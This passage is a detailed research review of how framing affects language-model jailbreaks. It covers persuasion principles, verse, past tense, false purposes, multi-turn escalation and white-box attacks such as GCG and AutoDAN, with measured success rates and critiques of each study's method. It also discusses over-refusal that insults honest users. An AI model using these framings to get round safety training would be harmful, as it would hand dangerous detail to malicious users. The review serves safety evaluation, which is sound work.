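Qi and colleagues tried to extend the effect by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on artificial answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. When forced to start with five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and the retrained model 2.8%. The success rate of GCG, the suffix method, fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The retrained model did almost as well as the original on ordinary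 tasks.

None of those attacks used deceptive framing, but the theory suggests why a modest change of wording can turn a complete refusal into a complete answer. If the framing keeps the model from opening with its usual refusal, little else prevents it from answering. The theory doesn't explain why the framing changes the opening.

Later work has mainly tried to explain how training becomes shallow. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a model's tendency to continue whatever it has started. A model learns little from a token it already predicts well. If it gives the correct token a probability of 1%, the usual training loss is about 4.6; at 90%, the loss is about 0.1. The base model can already predict the rest of a refusal fairly well from the first words, so it learns mostly from those first words. The paper's proof assumes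 that later tokens become almost certain. In two Llama base models, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5, so the assumption holds only loosely.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a more general reason. Early tokens receive more training signal than late ones because they influence the prediction of every token after them, while late tokens affect little beyond their own prediction.

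Lyu and colleagues also dispute the remedy, arguing that training a model to refuse for longer is not enough. They found that a model can continue a short harmful passage even when the passage follows a long refusal. They say the model also has to learn to break off a harmful answer at any point.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and keeps the safety decision early. Its model first writes an assessment of the request, then a decision that governs the answer. Its training affects the whole assessment, with an effect that peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The model no longer depends on a stock opening phrase, but its assessment still has to be right, and a well-made framing gives it misleading evidence.

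### When honest and malicious users send the same words

None of these theories covers the problem that a nurse, a novelist or a security engineer may send exactly the same message as someone who intends harm. Even perfect training would not enable a model to tell from the message which of them sent it.

A user's apparent intent can strongly affect whether a model trained to refuse does so. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave the company's o3 model two explosives-related prompts that asked for the same information. It answered the more neutrally worded one in full and refused the other. Because o3 reasons about a request before answering, a shallow refusal habit is not an obvious explanation. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that, in another model, shifting only the internal estimate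 of the user's intent cut refusals from 98% to 62%.

A stated purpose often doesn't help a model tell honest users from malicious ones. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who ask a certain question is malicious. Half of the honest users mention a purpose, such as research, and all of the malicious users do, because they expect it to help. Out of a million users, 499,500 honest users and 1,000 malicious users would then state a purpose.

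| | States a purpose | States no purpose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 499,500 | 499,500 | 999,000 |
| **Malicious** | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 500,500 | 499,500 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a user is malicious is 0.1% before the model reads any stated purpose. Among users who state one, it is 1,000 out of 500,500, or about 0.2%. A stated purpose therefore roughly doubles the probability of malice, so a model that treats it as reassuring draws the opposite of the correct conclusion.

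The numbers are invented, but the rule is general. By Bayes' rule, a claim multiplies the odds of malice by

(share of malicious users who make the claim) / (share of honest users who make it)

The claim is reassuring only if this ratio is below 1, meaning honest users make the claim more often than malicious ones. A false purpose is easy to state, so once attackers learn that a claim works, they will all make it and the ratio will rise.

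Evidence that is hard to fake is more informative. If half of the honest users could show a professional credential and only 1% of the malicious ones could, seeing the credential would lower the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 0.002%. *Open problems with Claude's constitution*, an essay on the principles Anthropic has published for its Claude models, applies this to a user who claims to be a nurse. It argues that the model should trust the claim only if the signals behind it are hard enough to fake, and that the model's rule for deciding must still work when users largely know the rule.

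The calculation does not mean that a model should refuse everyone who gives a reason. In the example, about 99.8% of these users are honest, so refusing them all would turn away roughly 500 honest users for each malicious one. Answering is better on average if answering a malicious user does less than about 500 times as much harm as answering an honest one does good. For a few subjects, such as biological weapons, the harm could easily be greater than that.

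Mistaken suspicion also hurts users. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had used chatbots for mental health support said that refusals that treated their intentions as risky left them feeling frustrated, insulted or watched. Many wanted the model to ask a clarifying question before refusing, although they recognized that safeguards also have to deal with malicious users. Such a question can help an honest user explain what they need, but it also gives an attacker another chance to supply a false reason.

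### Judging the answer instead of the asker

OpenAI responded by making its safety training depend less on intent. Earlier training taught a model either to comply or to refuse, according to what the request seemed to be for. Safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced with GPT-5, is instead based on how dangerous the answer would be.

The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (*h*) and for safety (*s*), and gives the model a reward of

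*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness but is clearly dangerous, so *s* = 0 and its reward is 0. A safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, and an equally safe but curt refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 gets 0.1. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can.

Ideally, this removes most of the advantage an attacker gains by lying about a request's purpose, because the same detail is dangerous whoever asks for it. Intent still matters when a user openly states a wish to do harm, in which case OpenAI's policy is to refuse even information it would otherwise allow. A stated harmful purpose is stronger evidence of intent than a stated harmless one, since users who mean no harm have little reason to claim otherwise.

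Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts (those that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose) and by 10 points on malicious ones. On a separate set of biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

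GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides their safety training, so a comparison of two otherwise matched models is more informative. Human reviewers rated 90% of the answers from the model with safe-completion training as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. The clearest benefit was in helpfulness, where reviewers preferred the safe-completion model's answer 53% of the time and the other model's 30%. The prompts were a sample of ChatGPT traffic, not a set of deliberate jailbreaks, so these results provide little evidence about how the models handle determined attackers.

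Mismatched generalization can still occur when the model judges the answer, because the model has to recognize dangerous content that a framing has put in an unfamiliar form. This approach also shifts some of the burden to honest specialists, who may need exactly the detail that the model withholds.

The main objection since then is that a partial answer can be harmful too. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts written with the help of GPT-5.4. Each set contains benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

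On dual-use prompts, the grader judged 58.14% of high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52.06% of direct answers. Leaving out the steps often didn't remove the danger, because an overview can still explain a mechanism or identify a weak point. When a model turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely, the grader judged 18.65% of answers unsafe. Each model chose how to answer each prompt, so the models may have given high-level answers to the more dangerous requests. The figures therefore show that giving less detail is an unreliable safeguard, but not that it is worse than giving a full answer.

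The grader was least reliable on these ambiguous prompts. In a check on one model's answers, the grader's harm ratings differed from the human average by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while a single human reviewer differed from the others by 0.56. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between high-level answers and safer tasks is large.

Wording still had a large effect on whether models answered safely. In 25.37% of the paraphrase sets, a model gave safe answers to some versions and unsafe answers to others, although all the versions had the same meaning and none was designed as an attack. Models answered every version safely in only 53.24% of the sets.

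Uppaal and colleagues also asked each model what kind of answer would be appropriate for the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely. Some models often chose an unrestricted answer, so they had not recognized the risk. GPT-5.4, which has had safe-completion training, more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had given unsafe detail when answering those prompts. It also had the highest average score of the 20 models for answers that were both safe and helpful, at 0.56 out of 1.

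## Experiments that change only the framing of a request

Researchers measure how much a framing contributes to a harmful answer by sending the same request with and without the framing and comparing how often the model answers.

The version without the framing is called the control. The simplest control is the plain request, and comparing it with the framed message measures the effect of the whole message. But a framed message usually differs from a plain one in several ways, such as length, friendliness or number of turns. A matched control keeps the other features and leaves out only the one under study. If the model answers the two versions at clearly different rates, that feature caused the difference. The result doesn't explain why the model responds to the feature, or show that the answers were useful or that the framed message works better than the plain request.

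### Persuasion

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods that persuade people also work on a language model. It used seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make restricted substances.

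The researchers wrote two versions of the message for each principle. In the authority pair, for instance, both versions said that someone had promised the model's help, but only one named a famous expert. Across all pairs, the model complied with 33.3% of the control messages and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. This time, every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. With seven principles and two versions, the researchers ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in all. A language model rated each answer as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with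 those of two human raters. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | 2025, insult request: control → persuasion | 2026, substance requests: control → persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert's name | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | An easier request that the model has already granted | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
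| Reciprocity | A greater favour to the model | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | A time limit | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | A claim that many others do the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | A family tie | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

In the second experiment, compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. This is good evidence that the added features affect all three models.

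In the first experiment, compliance with the same insult request also ranged from 2% to 90% across the seven control messages. The social proof control had the 90% rate, and the persuasive version raised it by only 6 points. Compliance with the plain request, which served as the control for commitment, was 19%. Most of the social proof message's effect therefore came from wording it shared with its control, so comparing the two doesn't measure that part of the effect.

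In the second experiment, the published example of the commitment control is again just the plain request. Commitment controls had an average compliance rate of 47%, higher than the persuasive messages based on authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. If the example is typical, an attacker would have done better to ask plainly than to use any of these four principles. Each of the four increased compliance only relative to a similar message that lacked it. Meincke and colleagues caution that effects depended heavily on how they worded each principle, and that the results do not rank the principles in general.

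Individual cases also differed widely from the averages. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, an article about the experiment, reports that for one steroid, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the message presented the person asking as a relative instead of a stranger. Across all models and substances, the same change raised compliance from 23% to 45%.

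The main weakness of the second experiment is its choice of requests. After a pilot test, the researchers kept only substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This makes an effect easier to detect, since persuasion cannot raise a compliance rate that is already 100% and may not raise one that is firmly at 0%. But the 16-point rise therefore applies to borderline requests and is weak evidence about the most dangerous subjects, which developers train models to refuse most consistently.

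Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing, in which people defer to experts and return favours, to respond to social cues, and that training on human feedback then rewards polite and cooperative answers. They call the result "parahuman" behaviour. The experiments show that models respond to some of the same cues as people, but they don't test this explanation, and the behaviour could have other causes.

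### Past tense and verse

Some framings change only a request's grammar or style, not its purpose. The best-known early example is the past tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that models trained to refuse harmful requests often answered them when they were phrased in the past tense. They attributed this to mismatched generalization, because the safety training examples included few past-tense requests.

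Safety training carried over well to other languages and to some encodings, which makes the failure with tense surprising. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents an idea in much the same way across languages, but has to represent different tenses differently. They also showed that training a model on past-tense examples could fix the problem. Llama 3 was already fairly robust when its instructions encouraged it to refuse.

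These results come from 2024 models, not current ones. The past-tense framing also makes responses harder for the judge to score, because a question about how people once did something may be a request for history, which a model can answer truthfully without giving usable instructions.

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote 1,200 harmful prompts as poems. The prompts covered 12 categories and came from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry group. The researchers sent each prompt in both versions once to each of 25 models from nine companies, with no follow-up messages. Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and five people labelled 600 of them as a check.

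On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 8.08% of the prose prompts and 43.07% of the poems. The rates varied so much between companies that few models were close to the average.

| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% |
| Qwen | 6.32% | 62.20% |
| Mistral AI | 21.89% | 70.65% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.05% | 52.20% |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% |
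| xAI | 11.88% | 34.99% |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% |

The prose rates don't predict the verse rates well. Qwen's models were safer than Meta's when asked in prose but much less safe when asked in verse. This is consistent with mismatched generalization.

Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 2.27% to 0.60% when requests were put into verse, so the title's claim that verse is a "universal" jailbreak is too strong. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the rate for verse was lowest for the smallest model and highest for the largest. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may not understand the metaphors well enough to find the request, or may tend to refuse anything unusual. If a model cannot follow the poem, its rate is low because it misses the request. Size doesn't always matter, since Gemini's three versions all had rates of about 65%.

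The study is often cited for another figure, the 62% success rate of 20 poems that the researchers wrote themselves. Rates ranged from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the study gives no rates for these 20 requests in prose, and they cover different subjects from the 1,200 prompts, so the 62% figure doesn't show how much the verse contributed.

Even the paired comparison does not isolate the effect of poetic form, because the poems also use metaphor, imagery and narrative, and a language model wrote them. A plain prose paraphrase by the same model would have been a better control, since it would show how much of the rise came from rewriting alone. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which features of the poems weakened refusals.

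The exact rates are also uncertain. All three judges were among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the poems. The judges' instructions counted "affirmative or compliant engagement" with a harmful request as unsafe, so an answer could count as unsafe even if it contained nothing useful. Bisconti and colleagues believe their rates are probably too low because they labelled cautiously, though they also cite evidence that model judges tend to report too many unsafe answers. Such errors would not easily explain the gap between DeepSeek's 72% and Anthropic's 5%, but they might explain smaller differences.

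### False purposes and changed tasks

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tried to find out which safeguard fails when a framing works. They divide a system's safeguards into four checkpoints, two for the user's input and two for the model's output. In each pair, one checks for harmful words and the other checks the purpose of the words.

The researchers chose 81 harmful requests from four public benchmarks and altered them in up to 13 ways, each meant to get past one checkpoint. With the unaltered requests, this gave 1,104 cases per model, or 3,312 across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the answers, and it agreed with manual labels on 91% of a sample of 100.

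The judge placed each answer on a scale from 0, a full refusal, to 3, full compliance. The ordinary success rate in the study counts only answers at level 3. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also calculate a weighted rate that gives credit for partial answers:

weighted rate = (*n*₁/3 + 2*n*₂/3 + *n*₃) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of answers, and *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ are the numbers at levels 1, 2 and 3. A model that gave most but not all of the requested information in every answer would have an ordinary rate of 0% and a weighted rate of 67%. Over the whole study, the ordinary rate was 22.6% and the weighted rate was 52.7%.

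The table gives the ordinary rate first and the weighted rate second.

| Change to the request | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2%, 7% | 2%, 7% | 11%, 21% |
| Disguised or milder words | 3%, 10% | 3%, 8% | 12%, 22% |
| A false purpose or fictional setting | 7%, 62% | 3%, 45% | 33%, 72% |
| A different output format, plus a false purpose | 61%, 87% | 24%, 51% | 34%, 78% |
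| A different question, plus a false purpose | 47%, 82% | 39%, 80% | 33%, 78% |

Disguising the harmful words no longer achieved much, seemingly because these models understood the requests anyway. Altering the spelling or splitting up the text worked slightly less well than asking plainly on all three models, and Claude sometimes remarked on the trick as it refused. Milder wording helped a little.

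A false purpose or fictional setting had a much larger effect on the weighted rate, but the ordinary rate rose by only one point for Claude and five for GPT-5. Almost all of the effect on these two models was therefore an increase in partial answers. How serious this is depends on what those answers contained. Some of GPT-5's may be the overviews that its safe-completion training is meant to produce, although Uppaal and colleagues found that such overviews are often unsafe.

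Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that the output checkpoints are the weakest, because the last two groups of changes had the highest rates. Their experiment doesn't establish this because, as they point out, the prompts in these groups also contained a false purpose, so the rates reflect both changes together. To separate the two effects, a researcher would also have to test the new format without the false purpose. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also saw only the final answer, and a refusal looks much the same whether it comes from the model's training or from a separate filter. They describe the four checkpoints as a useful abstraction, not as a claim about how the systems are built.

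The last group has a further problem because its changes replaced a request for how to do something harmful with a question about how to recognize or investigate it. That question may deserve an answer, although the answer could still reveal dangerous details. The judge was given only the category of harm, so it could not check whether an answer fulfilled the original request. Some of the highest rates in the study may therefore come from models answering a more acceptable question.

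The same difficulty affects the benchmark of disguised requests in *Behind the Mask* (Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2025). It contains 400 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones. The harmful prompts look like ordinary engineering or scientific design tasks, but someone could use the results to cause harm. The researchers score answers on seven scales, including technical feasibility, safety awareness and educational value, which gives more detail than a single label of safe or unsafe.

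Zheng and colleagues report that models gave much safer answers to the benign prompts than to the disguised harmful ones. But the two sets ask for different things, so this comparison cannot measure how much the disguise helped. Models would probably give less safe answers to the harmful requests even without the disguise. Measuring its effect would require a third set with the same harmful requests in plain words. Some of the tasks also have legitimate uses, so it is debatable whether a model should refuse them.

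### Framing spread over several turns

The most widely reported tests of framing over several turns come from Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. Both companies sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection, which is a reason to look closely at their methods.

*Deceptive Delight*, a 2024 report by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, tests a method that places a harmful topic among harmless ones over two or three turns. The team wrote 40 harmful topics, made five versions of the attack for each, and ran every version five times on each of eight models, which are now old, for 8,000 cases in total. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and for quality, and an attack succeeded if the answer scored at least 3 on both. The average success rate was 64.6%, compared with 5.8% when the researchers sent the topics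 directly.

The difference is large, and the quality score excludes some empty answers. But the team switched off the content filters, so the result applies to the models and not to the products people used. The team also withheld the models' names, which makes the test impossible to repeat exactly. Answers became more harmful and more detailed between the second and third turns, but a fourth turn did not increase either, and some models began to refuse.

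The control was a direct request, so the two conditions differed in the number of turns as well as the framing. A matched control would have placed the plain request at the end of a harmless conversation of the same length. Without this control, the test cannot show how much of the effect came from the harmless topics and how much from continuing the conversation.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) report Cisco's test of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

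Cisco published its report in May 2026. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The same passage gives a range of 8% to 88%, but in Cisco's report that range covers attacks on many subjects, so it is not the success rate for biological weapons.

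Extra turns helped the attacker against some models and hurt against others. The attack success rate rose from 18.10% with single prompts to 73.35% over several turns for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. It fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models, by almost 35 percentage points for Nova Lite. A model's result on single prompts is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a longer conversation.

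Cisco's single prompts were also attacks, including impersonation and paraphrase, so neither rate shows what the models would have answered if asked plainly. The 6,986 attacks took place in only 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model. Attacks within one conversation probably influence each other, which would make the results less precise than those from 6,986 independent attacks. Like Unit 42, Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would have.

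One of their comparisons changed only a model setting and kept the framing the same. When the researchers turned on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate over several turns fell by 44.83 points. It is unclear whether reasoning has this effect in other models, and the Wharton experiments show that reasoning doesn't remove the effect of persuasion.

An earlier Cisco test covered eight open-weight models. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, the success rates of attacks over several turns ranged from 25.86% for a Google model to 92.78% for a Mistral model. These rates were two to ten times those for single prompts. The two tests used different models, so comparing their results doesn't show whether the problem has shrunk.

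### Whether the effects are shrinking

Persuasion raised compliance by 39 points in the first Wharton experiment and by 16 in the second. Meincke and colleagues say that reasoning models are more resistant, and some of the models identified the tactic in their reasoning. But the second experiment used different requests as well as newer models, and either change could explain the smaller effect. The researchers consider the insult requested in the first experiment easier to obtain. The effect of social proof, however, grew from 6 points to 19, probably because compliance in the first experiment's control for that tactic was already close to 100%.

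A better test would put the same prompts to older and newer models and score the responses with the same judge. Jordan did this in August 2026, in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, for a persuasion technique not among the Wharton seven. A person using the door-in-the-face technique makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. The technique has worked on people in experiments since the 1970s.

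Jordan tested nine models on 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution. Models often decline such questions, though they are not harmful. Jordan asked each question directly, after a harmless exchange on the same topic, and after the model had refused a larger version of the question. Each condition was run ten times per question, and an answer counted as compliant only if two judge models from other companies both classified it that way.

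The effect of the technique on a model is the average difference across the questions:

effect = (1/*n*) × Σ (*fᵢ* − *dᵢ*)

In this formula, *n* is the number of questions, *fᵢ* is the share of attempts at question *i* that succeeded after the refusal, and *dᵢ* is the share that succeeded when Jordan asked directly.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless exchange | After refusing a larger request | Effect, in points |
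|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

Among the Claude Opus models, the effect was smaller in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.5, but largest in Opus 5, the newest. The technique also helped with Claude Sonnet 5 and made no clear difference with GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash. It made the other three models more likely to refuse, so a framing that works on one company's models can have the opposite effect on another's.

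The technique's measured effect also depends on the control. Putting a harmless exchange before the question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. The technique reduced Haiku 4.5's compliance by 16 points compared with asking the question directly, but raised it by 13.5 points compared with asking after a harmless exchange. Only the first comparison shows whether the technique is worth using for an attacker. Jordan calculates that switching between these two controls would reverse the conclusion for five of the nine models.

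In another condition, the model first refused a large request on an unrelated topic. Every model then complied less than it did after refusing a larger version of the same question, so stepping down to a smaller request does have some effect. The models differed in how they responded to having just refused something. An unrelated refusal raised Opus 5's compliance with the next question by 16.8 points and lowered Haiku 4.5's by 30.5. Jordan suggests that models try to remain consistent with their previous answer, but the experiment measured only behaviour and cannot confirm this.

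The opinion questions all follow one pattern, and Jordan selected them because Opus 5 had refused each at least once. Jordan therefore also tried the technique on requests from public benchmarks that models sometimes refused. Most of these asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. The technique did not significantly increase compliance in any of the six models tested, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points.

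Changing what the benchmark requests asked for had a much greater effect. Jordan had 265 of the requests for usable content rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Models answered 263 of the new versions on all four attempts. Chance variation alone would have produced only about 29 such cases. The user gets an explanation instead of the usable content, so these are not successful jailbreaks, and a study that counted them as successes would greatly overstate the effect of framing.

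## Experiments that compare black-box and white-box attacks

Researchers commonly describe white-box attacks as stronger than black-box ones. Hong and colleagues write that access to a model's internals enables "fundamentally stronger strategies", and Wu and colleagues say white-box attacks are typically very effective and predictable. The usual explanation is that white-box attackers can use gradients to guide their search for a working prompt, while black-box attackers can seldom tell from a refusal alone how close an attempt came.

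Someone who has the weights can still type a role-play request into the model, so their best attack is at least as good as the best black-box attack. Only experiments can show how much better it is, but most of them compare particular published methods, which may use the weights well or badly.

### The same attacks on hosted and local models

Hong and colleagues' 16 black-box attacks succeeded an average of 26.5% of the time against the six hosted models and 36.8% against the five local ones, which the researchers ran on their own machines. None of these attacks uses the model's weights, so access to the weights doesn't explain the difference.

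| | Hosted models | Local models | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean rate** | 10.3% | 36.0% | 25.7 |
| **Induced harmfulness** | 20.4% | 21.2% | 0.8 |
| **Attack suppression** | 4.2% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| **Attack success rate** | 26.5% | 36.8% | 10.3 |

The success rate is the clean rate plus induced harmfulness minus attack suppression, so the gap of about 10 points has three parts. The local models gave many more harmful answers to plain requests, which put them 25.7 points ahead before any attack. The attacks turned slightly more of their safe answers harmful, which added 0.8 points, but also stopped many more of their harmful answers, which subtracted 16.1 points. The local models' higher success rate therefore comes from their answers to plain requests, and the attacks narrowed the gap.

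Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in induced harmfulness. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 points lower on the hosted models to 1.3 points higher.

Although the attacks induced equal harmfulness in the two groups, the local models were easier to jailbreak when measured by the share of safe answers that turned harmful. An attack can turn an answer harmful only if the plain request got a safe one, and the local models gave safe answers to just 64.0% of plain requests, compared with 89.7% for the hosted models. The attacks turned about 33% of these safe answers harmful on the local models and 23% on the hosted ones. The comparison is not exact, because the two groups had refused different requests.

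The difference in suppression is also smaller when measured this way. The attacks stopped about 56% of the harmful answers that local models gave to plain requests, and about 41% of those that hosted models gave. Much of the 16-point difference arises because the hosted models gave few harmful answers to plain requests.

The rest may reflect the local models' weaker ability to follow altered requests. On these models, suppression was highest for attacks that encode a request or split it into parts. In one case, Ministral-8B wrote a deceptive message when asked plainly but returned nothing when the attack scrambled the text.

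The near-equality between the two groups in the table depends on how DeepSeek-V3 is classified. Its weights are public, but Hong and colleagues used it through a service and counted it as black-box. When the models are grouped by whether their weights are public, induced harmfulness averages 17.1% for the five closed models and 23.8% for the six open-weight ones.

Even a clear difference between the groups would not show that access to the models' internals caused it. Hong and colleagues point out that the hosted models also differ from the local ones in size, safety training and how companies serve them. Training alone may matter a great deal. Between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, induced harmfulness was 31.7% and 4.7%, respectively.

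### Different attacks on the same models

A better test compares the 16 black-box attacks with Hong and colleagues' four white-box ones on the same five local models.

| Model | Black-box attacks, average | White-box attacks, average | Best black-box attack | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 24.8% | 48.3% | 71.0% | 81.1% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 46.4% | 47.0% | 85.0% | 96.0% |
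| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 55.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Phi-4-instruct | 29.5% | 30.4% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0% | 30.7% | 97.0% | 78.0% |
| **Mean** | **36.8%** | **42.3%** | **84.6%** | **86.8%** |

The average success rate was 5.5 percentage points higher for the white-box attacks than for the black-box ones. Of this difference, 1.3 points came from turning more safe answers harmful (induced harmfulness was 22.5% for the white-box attacks and 21.2% for the black-box ones). The other 4.2 points came from lower suppression, meaning that the white-box attacks lost fewer of the harmful answers that the models also gave to plain requests.

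The white-box attacks' advantage was 23.5 points on Ministral-8B but less than one point on Yi-1.5-6B and Phi-4-instruct. On Qwen3-8B, the black-box attacks did better by 13.3 points.

Four attacks are too few for a reliable average, especially when their results differ this much:

| White-box attack | Success rate | Induced harmfulness | Logged queries per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFSJ | 72.2% | 40.3% | 2.7 |
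| AutoDAN | 60.9% | 33.7% | 165.7 |
| COLD | 27.8% | 12.3% | 52.7 |
| GCG | 8.2% | 3.8% | 16.4 |

Without IFSJ, which shows the model examples of harmful requests with answers, the white-box average would be 32.3%, below the black-box average of 36.8%. Without GCG, the white-box average would be 53.6%. Leaving out GPTFuzzer, the best black-box attack, lowers the black-box average only to 33.6%, because 15 other attacks remain.

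The reversal on Qwen3-8B also depends heavily on IFSJ. The attack reached 81% to 98% on the other four models, but its overall average implies a rate of only about 5% on Qwen3-8B. If it had done as well on Qwen3-8B as on the others, the white-box average for that model would have been above 50%. Hong and colleagues ran IFSJ in one fixed configuration, designed for an older family of models, which may not have suited Qwen3-8B. An attacker who adapted it might have done much better.

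The usual explanation for why white-box attacks are strong does not fit the two most successful ones, AutoDAN and IFSJ. According to Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, AutoDAN improves its prompts based on how likely the target model is to begin a particular agreeable answer. IFSJ likewise needs only the scores behind the model's word probabilities, which is grey-box access by Hong and colleagues' own definitions. The two attacks they class as gradient-based, COLD and GCG, had the lowest success rates.

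GCG had a success rate of 8.2%, compared with 36.0% with no attack, because it stopped far more harmful answers than it produced. This shows that having the weights helps little without a method that uses them well. It doesn't prove that gradients are useless, since a different budget or configuration might have worked better.

A real attacker would not use all 20 attacks equally, so the best attack on each model is more relevant than the average. Choosing the best black-box attack for each model gives a mean success rate of 84.6%. Choosing from all 20 attacks gives 90.6%, so including the white-box attacks adds six percentage points.

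Even that small gain is uncertain, because Hong and colleagues ran the main experiment only once. They later repeated GPTFuzzer three times on two of the models. On Llama-3.1-8B it reached 100% every time, compared with 90% in the main experiment and 98% for the best white-box attack.

Black-box attackers can also do better by changing the model that helps write their prompts. When Hong and colleagues tried four such helpers with ABJAttack, one of the 16 attacks, and changed nothing else, its success rate on Qwen3-8B ranged from 27% to 61%. For 88% of the requests, the attack succeeded with at least one of the four. The difference between the best and worst helpers was larger than the average advantage of white-box attacks, though this test covered only one attack on one model.

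### Queries and computation

On the same local models, Hong and colleagues logged an average of 59.3 queries per request for the white-box attacks, and between 1.0 and 3.4 for the different groups of black-box attacks. GPTFuzzer, which has a language model vary existing jailbreaks, used 1.9. The counts come from each method's own code and may include calls to helper models and judges. They don't measure the gradient computation that some white-box attacks need.

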